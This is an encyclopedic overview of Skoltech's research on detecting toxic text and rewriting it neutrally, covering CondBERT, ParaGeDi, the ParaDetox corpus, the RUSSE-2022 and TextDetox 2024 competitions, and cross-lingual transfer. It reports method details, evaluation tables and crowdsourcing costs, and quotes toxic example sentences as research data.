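# Skoltech's research on toxic text and text detoxification, including ParaDetox

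## 2021: Detecting toxic Russian text and the first attempts to rewrite it

Text detoxification means automatically rewriting a rude or insulting message so that it is neutral in tone, keeps its content and reads fluently. Alexander Panchenko's natural language processing group at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) in Moscow has worked on detoxification and on detecting toxic text since about 2021. The group's best-known product is ParaDetox, a collection of toxic English sentences paired with neutral rewrites, which the group published in 2022. International competitions later extended the method to fifteen languages.

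Slides by Skoltech researchers from 2021 list three papers, one on detecting inappropriate messages, one on detoxifying Russian text and one on detoxifying text with large neural models. The research came from Panchenko's group and from a laboratory that Skoltech ran jointly with Mobile TeleSystems (MTS), a Russian telecommunications company.

Social networks usually block toxic messages. In *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language*, Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed a softer step, in which software would detect rudeness while a user is still typing and suggest a civil version. The user, who might already have let off steam in the first draft, would decide what to send. The Russian social network VK already did something similar by suggesting stickers in place of rude words. The team also considered chatbots, which companies sometimes train on social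 media posts. This can make them toxic. Tinkoff Bank's chatbot, Oleg, for example, suggested that a user should have her fingers cut off. In the team's illustration, a chatbot insults a customer while confirming a restaurant booking. Rewriting that message would remove the insult but keep the time of the booking, which would be lost if the message were blocked.

### What counts as a successful rewrite

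"Toxicity" has no settled meaning. Some datasets count any swear word as toxic, while others count only insults aimed at somebody, and readers disagree about which messages are offensive. Dementieva's team treated a message as toxic if the people who labelled the data had judged it so. In the group's work, the word mostly covers rude, vulgar or insulting language. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) narrowed the definition for an international competition to texts that contain profanity, leaving out hateful messages that directly insult a person or group.

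The 2024 overview also contains a formal definition of text style transfer, the family of tasks that change a text's style while keeping its content. A style transfer model takes a source text, the style of that text (here toxic) and a target style (here neutral). It returns an output that must meet three conditions:

- σ(output) = neutral, where σ is a classifier that assigns a style to a text
- δ(source, output) ≥ t_δ, where δ measures how far two texts share their content
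- ψ(output) ≥ t_ψ, where ψ measures fluency

Researchers can set the thresholds t_δ and t_ψ to suit the task. Detoxification doesn't require perfect preservation of meaning or perfect fluency, because removing an insult always removes some meaning and people who write online make mistakes anyway.

A system can easily meet one or two of these conditions by neglecting the rest, so researchers combine them in a joint score, J. In *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models*, Dale and colleagues (2021) multiplied style accuracy, content similarity and fluency for each sentence, then averaged the products over all sentences. Suppose a system turns "I hate reading this shit" into "I hate reading this material" and scores 1, 0.8 and 0.9 on the three measures. Then J = 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A system that copies its input has perfect similarity and good fluency but fails on style, so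 it gets 0 × 1 × 1 = 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.67. A system that deletes everything also gets zero (1 × 0 × 0), because an empty output is harmless but shares no content with the source. When Dale and colleagues tested a general-purpose paraphraser, it stayed close to its input, including the rudeness, and got a low joint score.

### Messages that harm without being rude

A classifier that looks for rude language misses many messages that a company would not want its chatbot to write. For example, a chatbot could calmly recommend suicide to an unhappy user without swearing. In *Detecting Inappropriate Messages on Sensitive Topics that Could Harm a Company's Reputation*, Babakov and colleagues (2021) tried to detect such messages in Russian. They called a message inappropriate if it touches on a sensitive topic and could frustrate the reader or damage the speaker's reputation.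 Both conditions are needed because people can discuss topics such as drugs or religion without doing any harm. A follow-up, *Beyond Plain Toxic* (2022), treated toxicity as a special case of inappropriateness. In the journal version, Babakov, Logacheva and Panchenko (2023) listed the other kinds: covert toxicity, sweeping generalisations, incitement to crime, suicide or drug use, and remarks that provoke heated arguments.

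The team chose 18 sensitive topics, including politics, religion, weapons, drugs, crime, sexism, body shaming and sexual minorities. Workers on Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform then run by the Russian internet company Yandex, labelled messages in two phases. They first helped to sort the messages by topic, then judged whether each one was inappropriate. The team used texts about the sensitive topics because most random messages from the internet would have been harmless, and labelling them would have wasted money. According to Skoltech's *Neural model seeks 'inappropriateness' to reduce chatbot awkwardness*, the workers had to judge whether each message would harm the reputation of the company.

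With that wording, the researchers don't need a long list of rules, but the definition is left to the workers' intuition. A bank and a youth magazine might well answer differently.

The first version of the data held 25,679 messages labelled by topic and 82,063 labelled for inappropriateness. By the time of *Beyond Plain Toxic*, these had grown to 33,904 and 124,597. The group published both versions in the *inappropriate sensitive topics* repository and described them as the first datasets with such labels in any language.

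The group also trained classifiers on the data and released them. A vendor's catalogue page, PromptLayer's *russian-inappropriate-messages*, lists an accuracy of 89% for the inappropriateness model. Accuracy is a lenient measure here because a model that passes every message will also score well if most test messages are harmless. For the topic model, PromptLayer's *russian sensitive topics* lists F1 scores of 0.88 for drugs, 0.86 for weapons and 0.81 for religion, which are among its stronger categories. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that belong to the topic with the share of the topic's messages that the model finds.

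*A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian* (2023), a later comparison of language models, gives better evidence that the labels are consistent. It used the inappropriateness data as one of its tests, with an F1 score that gives equal weight to the harmless and inappropriate classes. All the models did well, and the large model FRED-T5-XL did best. Neural networks can evidently learn what the workers meant by "inappropriate", though a given company might define it differently.

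### Three ways to rewrite a sentence

Rewriting a toxic message requires producing new text, whereas detecting one only requires choosing a label. In 2021 the group had almost no examples of such rewrites to learn from. Translations of the same text are common, but people rarely publish an insult next to its polite equivalent. The group therefore tried methods that need few such pairs or none.

**CondBERT** edits single words. It builds on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and Dementieva and colleagues, who first presented their Russian experiments as a conference paper, describe the procedure as follows:

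1. A simple classifier learns to separate toxic from neutral sentences. In doing so it assigns every word a weight, which serves as that word's toxicity level.
2. The system blanks out each word in the input whose weight exceeds a threshold.
3. BERT proposes words for the blank. Beforehand, the researchers can train it further on toxic and neutral texts with a signal for the style, so that it learns which words go with which.
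4. The system lowers the probability of any proposed word that is itself toxic.
5. If one word is not enough, the system builds a longer phrase and scores it by the harmonic mean of its words' probabilities. One very unlikely word is then enough to sink a phrase.

The method needs only a set of toxic texts and a set of neutral ones, not sentence pairs. It also leaves most of the sentence unchanged, which helps preserve the content. However, the result can be ungrammatical, because a polite word does not always fit into a sentence built around a swear word.

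**ParaGeDi** writes the whole sentence anew. Dale and colleagues took a paraphraser, a model that restates a sentence in other words, and let a small second model steer it away from rudeness. Call the toxic source x, the words written so far y and a candidate for the next word w. ParaGeDi picks the next word according to

P(w | x, y, neutral) ∝ P_para(w | x, y) × P_style(neutral | y, w)

The first factor is the paraphraser's probability for the word, and the second is the style model's estimate of the probability that the text is neutral with that word added. Suppose the paraphraser gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6 and "person" 0.3, while the style model estimates that the text has a 0.05 probability of being neutral with "idiot" and 0.9 with "person". The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so "person" is now nine times as likely as "idiot".

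The style model is a language model with one control code for toxic text and another for neutral text. It computes the probability of the words under each code. In the simplest case, the estimate used in the formula is the neutral probability divided by the sum of the two. ParaGeDi doesn't need toxic–neutral pairs either, because the paraphraser learns from ordinary paraphrases.

Dale and colleagues tested detoxification with ParaGeDi and CondBERT only in English, and a comparison with models trained on ParaDetox came a year later. Other researchers soon used the two methods as baselines. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) includes sample outputs that show how they differ. For one input, CondBERT kept the colloquial "ain't nobody got time to pick all that cotton", while ParaGeDi produced "Because nobody has time to pick up all the cotton". ParaGeDi's grammar is more standard, but the allusion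 to slavery remains in both outputs because no single word carries it.

**detoxGPT** learns from only 200 pairs of sentences. The researchers picked toxic Russian sentences, rewrote them by hand, and used the pairs to fine-tune ruGPT3, a Russian text generator available with 125, 350 or 760 million parameters. Each training example consisted of a toxic sentence, a separator and the neutral version, so the model learned to continue a toxic sentence with a neutral rewrite. For comparison, the team also tried the smallest model without fine-tuning, once with only an instruction to paraphrase and once with the pairs in the prompt.

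### The Russian results

For training and testing, the team merged two public collections of comments from the Russian social networks Odnoklassniki and Pikabu into a dataset of 163,187 texts, 19% of them toxic. They set aside 10,000 toxic sentences for testing. Two simple systems served as baselines. Delete removes every word that is on a list of toxic words, and Retrieve returns the most similar non-toxic sentence from the collection instead of rewriting the original.

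To combine the metrics in these experiments, the team used the geometric mean (GM) of style accuracy, content similarity and the inverse of perplexity, instead of J, which was adopted later. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so lower values should mean more natural text. In the extended journal version, Dementieva and colleagues added a human evaluation of 200 sentences, chosen because they were intelligible and looked possible to detoxify. Four of the authors rated the outputs. The last column shows how suitable they found the output for a civil conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

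| System | Style (automatic) | Similarity (automatic) | Perplexity | GM | Style (people) | Content (people) | Fluency (people) | Acceptability (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.27 | 0.96 | 264 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Retrieve | 0.91 | 0.85 | 66 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| detoxGPT-large | 0.61 | 0.77 | 37 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| CondBERT (RuBERT) | 0.52 | 0.86 | 247 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
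| CondBERT (Geotrend) | 0.66 | 0.86 | 210 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

RuBERT and Geotrend are two versions of BERT for Russian, both fine-tuned here.

The detoxGPT-large model scored highest on the automatic measures, with a narrow but statistically significant lead over Retrieve. Fine-tuning on the 200 pairs produced this result. When given only an instruction, the smallest model reached a style accuracy of 0.93 by writing polite but irrelevant text.

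The human ratings reversed the GM ranking. Delete, last of the five systems by GM, had the most acceptable output, even though the raters were comparing it with their own systems. They still found few usable sentences from any system. Only 32 of Delete's 200 outputs were non-toxic, faithful and fluent, compared with 23 for each version of CondBERT and 19 for detoxGPT.

The table shows where the automatic measures went wrong. Retrieve scored 0.85 for content similarity, although human raters found its sentences almost unrelated to the input (0.08). The similarity measure averaged the numerical representations of all the words in a sentence, and these averages are similar for most comments. Perplexity had an even larger effect. It varies by a factor of seven across the systems, far more than the similarity scores do, and ranking the systems by GM gives exactly the same order as ranking them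 by perplexity. Yet the raters gave detoxGPT, which had the best perplexity, the lowest fluency score because it tended to add repetitive or irrelevant words after the main sentence.

In one example from the conference paper, the input was "I'm adding you to the list of buttheads" in the authors' translation. Delete returned "I'm adding you to a list", which is polite but unclear. CondBERT produced the ungrammatical "I'm adding you to the list of to." The largest detoxGPT wrote a fluent sentence about a list of "people who don't meet your expectations", which changed the meaning.

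Some outputs passed on style, content and fluency but were still unfit for a civil conversation. "What century are you from?", for example, is still meant to offend even though the rude words have been removed. Babakov and colleagues had built their dataset for this sort of remark, but none of the rewriting systems used it. Raters agreed least on acceptability (a Cohen's kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so small differences in the last column mean little.

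The team considered whether CondBERT could be made to add insults instead of removing them, and thought it poorly suited to this. Toxic sentences contain telltale words that have neutral synonyms, but neutral sentences have no equivalent words that a system could find and replace with abuse.

Dementieva and colleagues concluded that no single method was best on every measure. Some sentences need only a deletion, others need a synonym, and some make sense only when completely rephrased. They therefore recommended combining the methods and choosing among them for each sentence. Their analysis gives this plan uncertain support. They reported quite a few sentences that only one system had handled well, which should favour a combination, but they took this as a sign that combining would hardly help. They also suggested that a larger parallel corpus might improve the detoxGPT models, which had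 learned from 200 handwritten pairs.

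## 2022: ParaDetox and the Russian detoxification competition

Researchers had written the 200 training pairs for detoxGPT themselves, which is too slow for a large corpus. For *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers on Toloka write the pairs. Crowd workers had written style transfer pairs before, for example by turning informal English into formal English, but experts then checked their sentences. Other crowd workers checked the ParaDetox pairs, which made the corpus cheap.

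### Three tasks for one sentence

The team took toxic sentences from Reddit, from Twitter and from a collection of comments published by Jigsaw, a Google unit. It kept short ones, of 5 to 20 words or word pieces, that a toxicity classifier had marked as toxic with a confidence above 0.8. One of the team's illustrations is "You realize that's stupid, don't you?" Such a sentence passes through three tasks:

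1. A worker rewrites it so that it does not sound offensive and keeps its meaning, for example as "Do you realize that's wrong?" The worker can also choose "I can't rewrite the text" and give a reason.
2. Other workers see both sentences and answer whether they mean the same. This check also catches gibberish, which cannot mean the same as the original.
3. Workers see only the rewrite and answer whether it contains insults or swear words.

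The pair enters the corpus only if it passes both checks.

The instructions relied on examples because the team found it hard to define the kind of toxicity it wanted removed. Dementieva's doctoral thesis, *Methods for Fighting Harmful Multilingual Textual Content* (2022), lists some of these examples. "An unsuitable president" is a good rewrite of "A president who is an idiot". "You are a great guy" is a bad rewrite of "You are an idiot" because it turns criticism into praise, and a neutral sentence can still be negative.

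Workers earned $0.02 for rewriting a page of five sentences. For a page of twelve checks, they earned $0.02 if they were checking meaning and $0.01 if they were checking toxicity, and the most accurate workers earned more. The team paid for checks immediately but paid for a rewrite only after it had passed both checks. This gave workers a reason to take care, since simple filters could catch copied or nonsensical answers but not fluent rewrites that changed the meaning. Workers could also answer "I can't rewrite". Without this option, they would have produced many poor rewrites of sentences that couldn't be detoxified. The team paid for this answer only if at least one other worker had given it for the same sentence, so that workers couldn't earn money by skipping everything.

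Three to five people answered each check. To combine their answers, the team used a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It estimates how reliable each worker is from how often that worker agrees with the others, recalculates the answers with more weight for reliable workers, and repeats the two steps. Suppose that one worker who is right 95% of the time says two sentences match, while two workers who are right 60% of the time say they don't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds of a match are

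(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60)² ≈ 8.4 to 1,

which is a probability of 89%. The reliable worker outweighs the other two. The team would still discard this pair, because it accepted only answers with a confidence above 90%.

The method estimates workers' reliability only from how much they agree with each other. If most workers share a mistaken idea of what is offensive, it will rate them as the reliable ones.

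### What the workers could and could not rewrite

Three workers tried each of the 21,000 sentences. They produced 20,437 usable rewrites of 12,610 sentences, for a total of $811.55.

| Source | Inputs | Sentences with a usable rewrite | Usable rewrites | Cost per rewritten sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 7,000 | 3,054 | 4,082 | $0.08 |
| Reddit | 7,000 | 4,947 | 8,681 | $0.06 |
| Twitter | 7,000 | 4,609 | 7,674 | $0.06 |
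| All of ParaDetox | 21,000 | 12,610 | 20,437 | $0.07 |

About 40% of the inputs produced nothing usable. Some were too garbled to understand. Others, such as "ignorant to me means without knowledge", were not toxic, but the classifier had mistaken them for toxic. In the rest, the message itself was offensive. "Obviously feminists cant be good mothers or wives" contains no rude word, and any faithful rewrite would be just as insulting. The team left all these sentences out of the parallel corpus but released them separately, according to *ParaDetox*, the corpus's page on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. A model trained on ParaDetox therefore learns to remove rude wording but sees few examples of hostile ideas.

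The workers mostly changed as little as possible, although nobody had told them to. They made an average of 1.36 changes per sentence and reduced the average sentence length from 12.1 to 10.4 words. Deleting or replacing a common swear word accounted for 28% of the edits to Reddit sentences, 22% for Twitter, and only 3% for Jigsaw, where the insults were more varied. Workers also corrected spelling and punctuation and made slang more formal.

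Some went too far and replaced neutral words such as "dead", "murder" and "penis" with euphemisms, apparently because they considered any sensitive subject inappropriate. Babakov and colleagues had distinguished sensitive topics from inappropriate messages in their dataset. Neither check would have stopped a euphemism, because it keeps the meaning and contains no insult.

The team also looked for existing pairs instead of commissioning new ones. ParaNMT is a collection of some 50 million English paraphrases made by machine translation, and a few of them pair a rude sentence with a polite one. A classifier and a similarity filter picked out 500,000 candidates, about 1% of the collection. Workers checked a random 6,000 for meaning and toxicity and approved 1,393. Checking costs much less than writing, but so many candidates failed that each approved pair cost $0.08, slightly more than a newly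 rewritten sentence.

### Training on the pairs

To find out whether the pairs were useful, the team fine-tuned BART, a language model already trained to restore damaged text, on 11,939 of the toxic sentences and all their rewrites. They held back another 671 toxic sentences for testing and checked these by hand.

The automatic joint score J combined a toxicity classifier, a comparison of sentence embeddings and a classifier of grammatical acceptability. Six language-processing researchers also judged outputs for 200 test sentences. Three people rated each output pass or fail on style, content and fluency, and the human joint score is the share of outputs that passed on all three. The table also includes CondBERT, which replaces toxic words one at a time, and ParaGeDi, which steers a paraphraser away from rudeness.

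| System | Similarity (automatic) | J (automatic) | Style (people) | Content (people) | Fluency (people) | Joint score (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| BART trained on 1,393 ParaNMT pairs | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| Delete | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
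| CondBERT | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Human references | 0.77 | 0.66 | – | – | – | – |

In the human evaluation, BART produced an acceptable sentence about three-quarters of the time, twice as often as ParaGeDi. Its advantage was that it kept the original meaning. For "your types of examples are idiotic", BART wrote that the examples "are not good", while CondBERT called them "very interesting". ParaGeDi turned a refusal to obey into "I'll do what you say". Without fine-tuning, BART mostly copied its input and had a J of 0.01, so the improvement came from fine-tuning on the paired sentences.

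However, the test contained only sentences that at least one worker could rewrite. BART's 76% doesn't apply to the 40% of inputs that the workers couldn't rewrite, which a system used on a real website would also receive.

BART also ranks first on the automatic scores, but for the other systems these scores match the human judgments poorly. CondBERT and ParaGeDi tie at 0.62, although people accepted more than twice as many of ParaGeDi's sentences. CondBERT also scores clearly higher than Delete on the automatic metric, despite scoring lower in the human evaluation. Its embedding similarity is a fairly high 0.77 because most of its words match the original, even where replacing a single word has reversed the meaning.

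The human references had a J of only 0.66, just below BART. This doesn't mean that BART writes better than people, because free rephrasing moves a sentence's embedding away from the original's and lowers the similarity score even if the meaning is the same. Delete, which only removes toxic words, has a similarity score of 0.93. Above a certain level, a higher J may therefore only mean that a system changes less.

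Logacheva and colleagues also trained BART on just 1,000 examples and concluded that this was enough for high-quality detoxification. At their prices, 1,000 examples would cost about $70, so almost any research group could build a corpus for its own language. But the evidence was an automatic J score of 0.62. ParaGeDi and CondBERT had the same automatic score, yet scored only 0.37 and 0.15 in human evaluation. Nobody rated the outputs of the 1,000-example model, and the team acknowledged that the result came from an unreliable measure and needed further investigation.

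The ParaNMT experiment offers better support. With only 1,393 pairs, BART reached a human score of 0.50, higher than every system trained without pairs. A small corpus clearly helps, but it may not be enough, since 0.50 is well short of 0.76. The gap could come from the number of pairs or from the poorer quality of machine-made paraphrases.

The group released its BART model and offered it through a website and a Telegram bot. Dementieva says in her thesis that MTS put detoxification models into its products.

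### Could the corpus make text toxic?

Because ParaDetox is a parallel corpus, anyone could reverse it and train a model to turn polite sentences into abusive ones. The team discussed this risk when it published the data.

The researchers' main reply was that the toxic sentences in the corpus are real posts, while the neutral ones are a kind of translation, and translated text differs from ordinary text in its vocabulary and grammar. A model trained in reverse, to make neutral text toxic, would learn from these artificial neutral sentences and might therefore handle real ones badly. The researchers had not tested this thoroughly and called it a hypothesis. Their own figures give some reason to doubt it, because with only 1.36 changes per sentence, most of a "translated" sentence is still the original post.

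They also argued that the corpus adds little to what an abuser can already do, because a simple program can insert obscene phrases into neutral text. This argument does not depend on the first, but it assumes that crude insertions would serve an abuser about as well as fluent insults.

### The Russian corpus

To repeat the process in Russian, the group translated the tasks, trained a Russian toxicity classifier, prepared new practice questions and admitted only workers from Russian-speaking regions. The sentences came from Odnoklassniki, Pikabu and Russian Twitter. Workers found them harder than the English ones. According to Dementieva, workers produced usable rewrites for only 8,500 of 30,000 inputs (28%), because many consisted of abuse with no particular content.

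The workers sometimes softened what a message said as well as its tone. One rewrite changed "these bastards should be shot for cruelty to animals" into "these people should be punished for cruelty to animals". The new version no longer calls for a killing, but the checkers accepted it as equivalent. Three researchers examined 200 randomly chosen pairs and judged at most 10% to be invalid.

The sources roughly agree on the number of toxic sentences but not on the number of pairs:

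- Dementieva counts 8,500 sentences with 15,560 rewrites, at a cost of $680.
- *MultiParaDetox* (2024), about the pipeline's later use in other languages, has the same 8,500 sentences but 11,200 pairs and a cost of $880.
- Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, count 8,622 sentences in the competition data, with 6,947 for training, 800 for development and 875 for testing.
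- Gusev (2022), in *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing*, a competitor's account, counts 11,090 pairs for training alone.

11,200 pairs looks too low for the whole competition corpus, because Gusev's figure would leave only 110 pairs for the 1,675 development and test sentences.

### RUSSE-2022

The group used this corpus for RUSSE-2022, a public competition at the Russian computational linguistics conference Dialogue. Skoltech ran it with MTS and SberDevices, a technology company owned by the bank Sber. Teams had until 31 January 2022 to develop their systems and then two weeks to process the test sentences, according to Dialogue's announcement, *Russian Text Detoxification*. The organisers' report, *RUSSE-2022* (2022), describes it as the first detoxification competition with parallel training data and human evaluation.

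Ten teams took part. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) reports 15 "participating solutions", probably because it includes the organisers' four baselines and the human references.

Crowd workers judged the final entries by answering the same questions about meaning and toxicity as in the data collection, plus one about grammar. An output passed on fluency if it was no less fluent than the original, because a detoxifier shouldn't have to fix a user's spelling. Sarcasm and veiled aggression counted as non-toxic. With three answers per item, about 10% of the labels were wrong, so the organisers collected 10 to 12 answers per item. The error rate then fell to at most 3% for style and content and 6% for fluency.

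| System | J (automatic) | Style (people) | Content (people) | Fluency (people) | Joint score (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| ruT5-clean | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| ruT5 baseline | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| ruT5-large | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Gusev's system | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| ruGPT3-XL | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
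| Delete | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Unchanged input | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| "Adversarial" entry | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The best systems were versions of ruT5, a Russian model that converts one text into another, fine-tuned on the pairs. The organisers supplied one as a baseline, and only one team beat it, using a larger ruT5 and cleaner input. The difference was not statistically significant. The corpus contributed more to the results than the teams' refinements did. In 2021, raters had found Delete's output more acceptable than that of any of the group's own systems. In 2022, a plain fine-tuned model scored almost four times as high as Delete.

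The choice of model also mattered. One competing team trained ruGPT3-XL, a much larger version of the model behind detoxGPT, on the new corpus and scored 0.50, a good result but clearly behind ruT5. Most of the gap was in content preservation, which had already been detoxGPT's weakness.

ruT5-clean came within 0.02 of the human references, but this says as much about the raters as about the system. Every reference had already passed checks for meaning and toxicity, and the researchers had inspected the test set. Even so, new workers rejected about a third of them. They followed strict rules, under which even a partial loss of meaning was a failure, and their agreement was only moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.39 and 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). Experts agreed with one another hardly any better. A perfect detoxifier would probably also have fallen well short of 1.

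The automatic score could be badly misleading. One team came first on it, with a J of 0.87, after adding artificial sentences that the automatic metrics rated highly to its training data, but people accepted only 2% of its output. Other teams had a milder form of this problem. Gusev had his system generate several candidates for each sentence and pick the one with the best automatic scores, which raised those scores but not the human ratings. He also found that adding typos to the toxic words changed the prediction of the organisers' toxicity classifier in 24% of cases.

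Logacheva and colleagues' analysis of the competition compared automatic and human joint scores sentence by sentence and found a correlation of only 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Automatic and human toxicity scores agreed most on systems that simply delete or replace rude words, and least on the adversarial entry and the human references. The automatic measures were thus least reliable for good rewrites. The researchers suggested ChrF, which counts the character sequences that an output shares with a human reference, as a partial substitute. But an unchanged toxic sentence scored 0.56 on ChrF, almost level with the best systems at 0.57.

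MERA, a Russian benchmark for language models, has since included the Russian corpus as a diagnostic task. According to *ruDetox*, MERA scores the task with J but does not count it toward a model's overall result.

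## 2022 to 2026: From two languages to fifteen

By 2022 the group had parallel corpora in English and Russian, but most languages had none. Cross-lingual transfer, in which a model learns detoxification from English pairs and applies it to other languages, would remove the need to collect more if it worked. It seemed plausible because a multilingual language model processes dozens of languages with the same network.

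In *Exploring Cross-lingual Textual Style Transfer with Large Multilingual Language Models*, Moskovskiy, Dementieva and Panchenko (2022) tested detoxification in Russian and English with mT5 and mBART, multilingual versions of T5 and BART. An mBART model trained on pairs in both languages worked in both, with a joint score J of 0.45 in Russian and 0.64 in English, a little above CondBERT's 0.42 and 0.62. Models trained only on English pairs failed in Russian. The best of them had a J of 0.20, while the same model trained on Russian pairs reached 0.48 and deleting toxic words gave 0.36. Transfer from Russian to English also failed.

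The team reported that the models mostly copied their input in the unfamiliar language. Copied sentences would have low style accuracy and very high similarity, but on Russian the best English-trained model had a style accuracy of 0.92 and a similarity of 0.40. It apparently removed much of the content along with the rudeness.

### Four ways to transfer

A year later, Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer*, compared four ways to detoxify Russian with English pairs, and the reverse:

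- **Backtranslation** translates a Russian sentence into English, detoxifies it and translates the result back. It needs no further training, but every sentence goes through three steps.
- **Training data translation** translates the English corpus into Russian once and trains a model on the result.
- **Multitask learning** adds the original English pairs, ordinary translations and Russian paraphrases to this training data.
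- **Adapter training** inserts a small layer between the encoder, which reads the sentence, and the decoder, which writes the new one. The researchers train only this layer, on English pairs. The layer should learn detoxification while the rest of the model keeps its knowledge of languages.

With an adapter, the model computes

output = Decoder(Adapter(Encoder(input)))

where the adapter consists of two linear transformations with a step between them that sets negative numbers to zero.

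Three bilingual annotators rated 50 outputs from each of the most promising systems. These are the results in Russian:

| Method | J (automatic) | Joint score (people) |
|---|---|---|
| ruT5 trained on Russian pairs | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Backtranslation | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Multitask learning | 0.32 | – |
| Adapter | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Training data translation | 0.26 | – |
| Delete | 0.21 | – |

Backtranslation had the best automatic score of the four methods, but the annotators much preferred the adapter. Only 56% of the backtranslated sentences kept their meaning, probably because many Russian insults have no close English equivalent and their content is lost in the first translation. In English, the annotators rated backtranslation higher, at 0.58 compared with 0.42 for the adapter.

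Dementieva and colleagues recommended the adapter for transfer from English to other languages, on the evidence of 50 sentences in one language. Before adding the adapter, the team had also trained mBART on Russian paraphrases and English–Russian translations, and many languages have far less of both kinds of data.

### Collecting pairs in more languages

Models trained on pairs in the target language were still better than any form of transfer, so the researchers kept collecting pairs. *MultiParaDetox* explains how to adapt the three-task ParaDetox pipeline to a new language. This requires toxic sentences, machine-translated instructions proofread by native speakers, and crowd workers who pass a language test. Besides the Russian corpus, the team built Ukrainian and Spanish ones.

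Crowd workers could rewrite 2,122 of 2,700 Ukrainian sentences (79%) but only 337 of 720 Spanish ones (47%). The source of the sentences probably explains much of this difference. Ukrainian had no collection of labelled toxic texts, so the team searched tweets for words on a list of obscenities. Such tweets often still make a point without the swear word. Many of the Spanish sentences came from hate speech datasets, where the message itself tends to be hostile.

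The project spent $849 on Ukrainian, or about $0.40 per rewritten sentence, and $278 on Spanish, or about $0.82 per sentence. The English corpus cost $0.07 per sentence.

To test the new pairs, the team trained mBART on them and compared it with mBART trained on a machine translation of the English corpus. With the new pairs, J rose from 0.31 to 0.51 in Ukrainian and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Russian. In Spanish, which had the fewest pairs, it rose only from 0.22 to 0.24. The models trained on translations left more toxicity in the text, since their training data lacked many of the insults people use in these languages.

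The comparison relied on automatic scores, and the Spanish ones are hard to believe. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model got the highest J (0.27), above the human references (0.22), although the team described its output as random.

### TextDetox 2024

The next step was TextDetox, a competition at PAN, which runs text-analysis competitions at the CLEF conference. By then Dementieva, the lead author of the organisers' report, was at the Technical University of Munich, while Panchenko and Daniil Moskovskiy were at Skoltech and the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI), both in Moscow. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024) lists who prepared the data. Dementieva and Moskovskiy handled English and Russian. Researchers in Hamburg prepared German, Chinese and Amharic, and others in Spain, the United Arab Emirates and India worked on Spanish, Arabic and Hindi.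 Ukrainian was the ninth language.

Each language had 1,000 sentence pairs, 400 for development and 600 for testing. At first, participants received the 400 toxic sentences without their rewrites and had training pairs only in English and Russian, so they had to rely on transfer from those two languages to the others. The organisers then released the 400 rewrites and asked for outputs for the 600 test sentences. The systems in the final results could therefore learn from 400 pairs in every language.

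For the automatic ranking, Dementieva and colleagues calculated

J = average of [style accuracy × similarity to the source × ChrF with the human reference]

ChrF replaced a fluency measure. It matches characters against a reference, so it penalises a natural rewrite that uses different words.

The organisers ranked 31 submissions automatically. For the final ranking, crowd workers judged 17 of them on 100 sentences per language. They decided whether the original or the rewrite was more offensive, whether both meant the same, and whether each was intelligible and correct. A rewrite got full marks for style if it was less offensive than the original, even if it was still somewhat rude. This was more lenient than RUSSE-2022, where workers judged whether the output itself was toxic.

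| System | J, nine languages (automatic) | Joint score, nine languages (people) | J, English (automatic) | Joint score, English (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.608 | 0.851 | 0.711 | 0.885 |
| SomethingAwful | 0.431 | 0.774 | 0.522 | 0.864 |
| SmurfCat | 0.523 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.832 |
| VitalyProtasov | 0.445 | 0.723 | 0.531 | 0.691 |
| nikita.sushko | 0.465 | 0.712 | 0.553 | 0.702 |
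| Team cake | 0.316 | 0.654 | 0.408 | 0.907 |
| Delete | 0.302 | 0.560 | 0.447 | 0.470 |
| Fine-tuned mT5 | 0.315 | 0.541 | 0.418 | 0.677 |
| Backtranslation | 0.205 | 0.411 | 0.506 | 0.726 |

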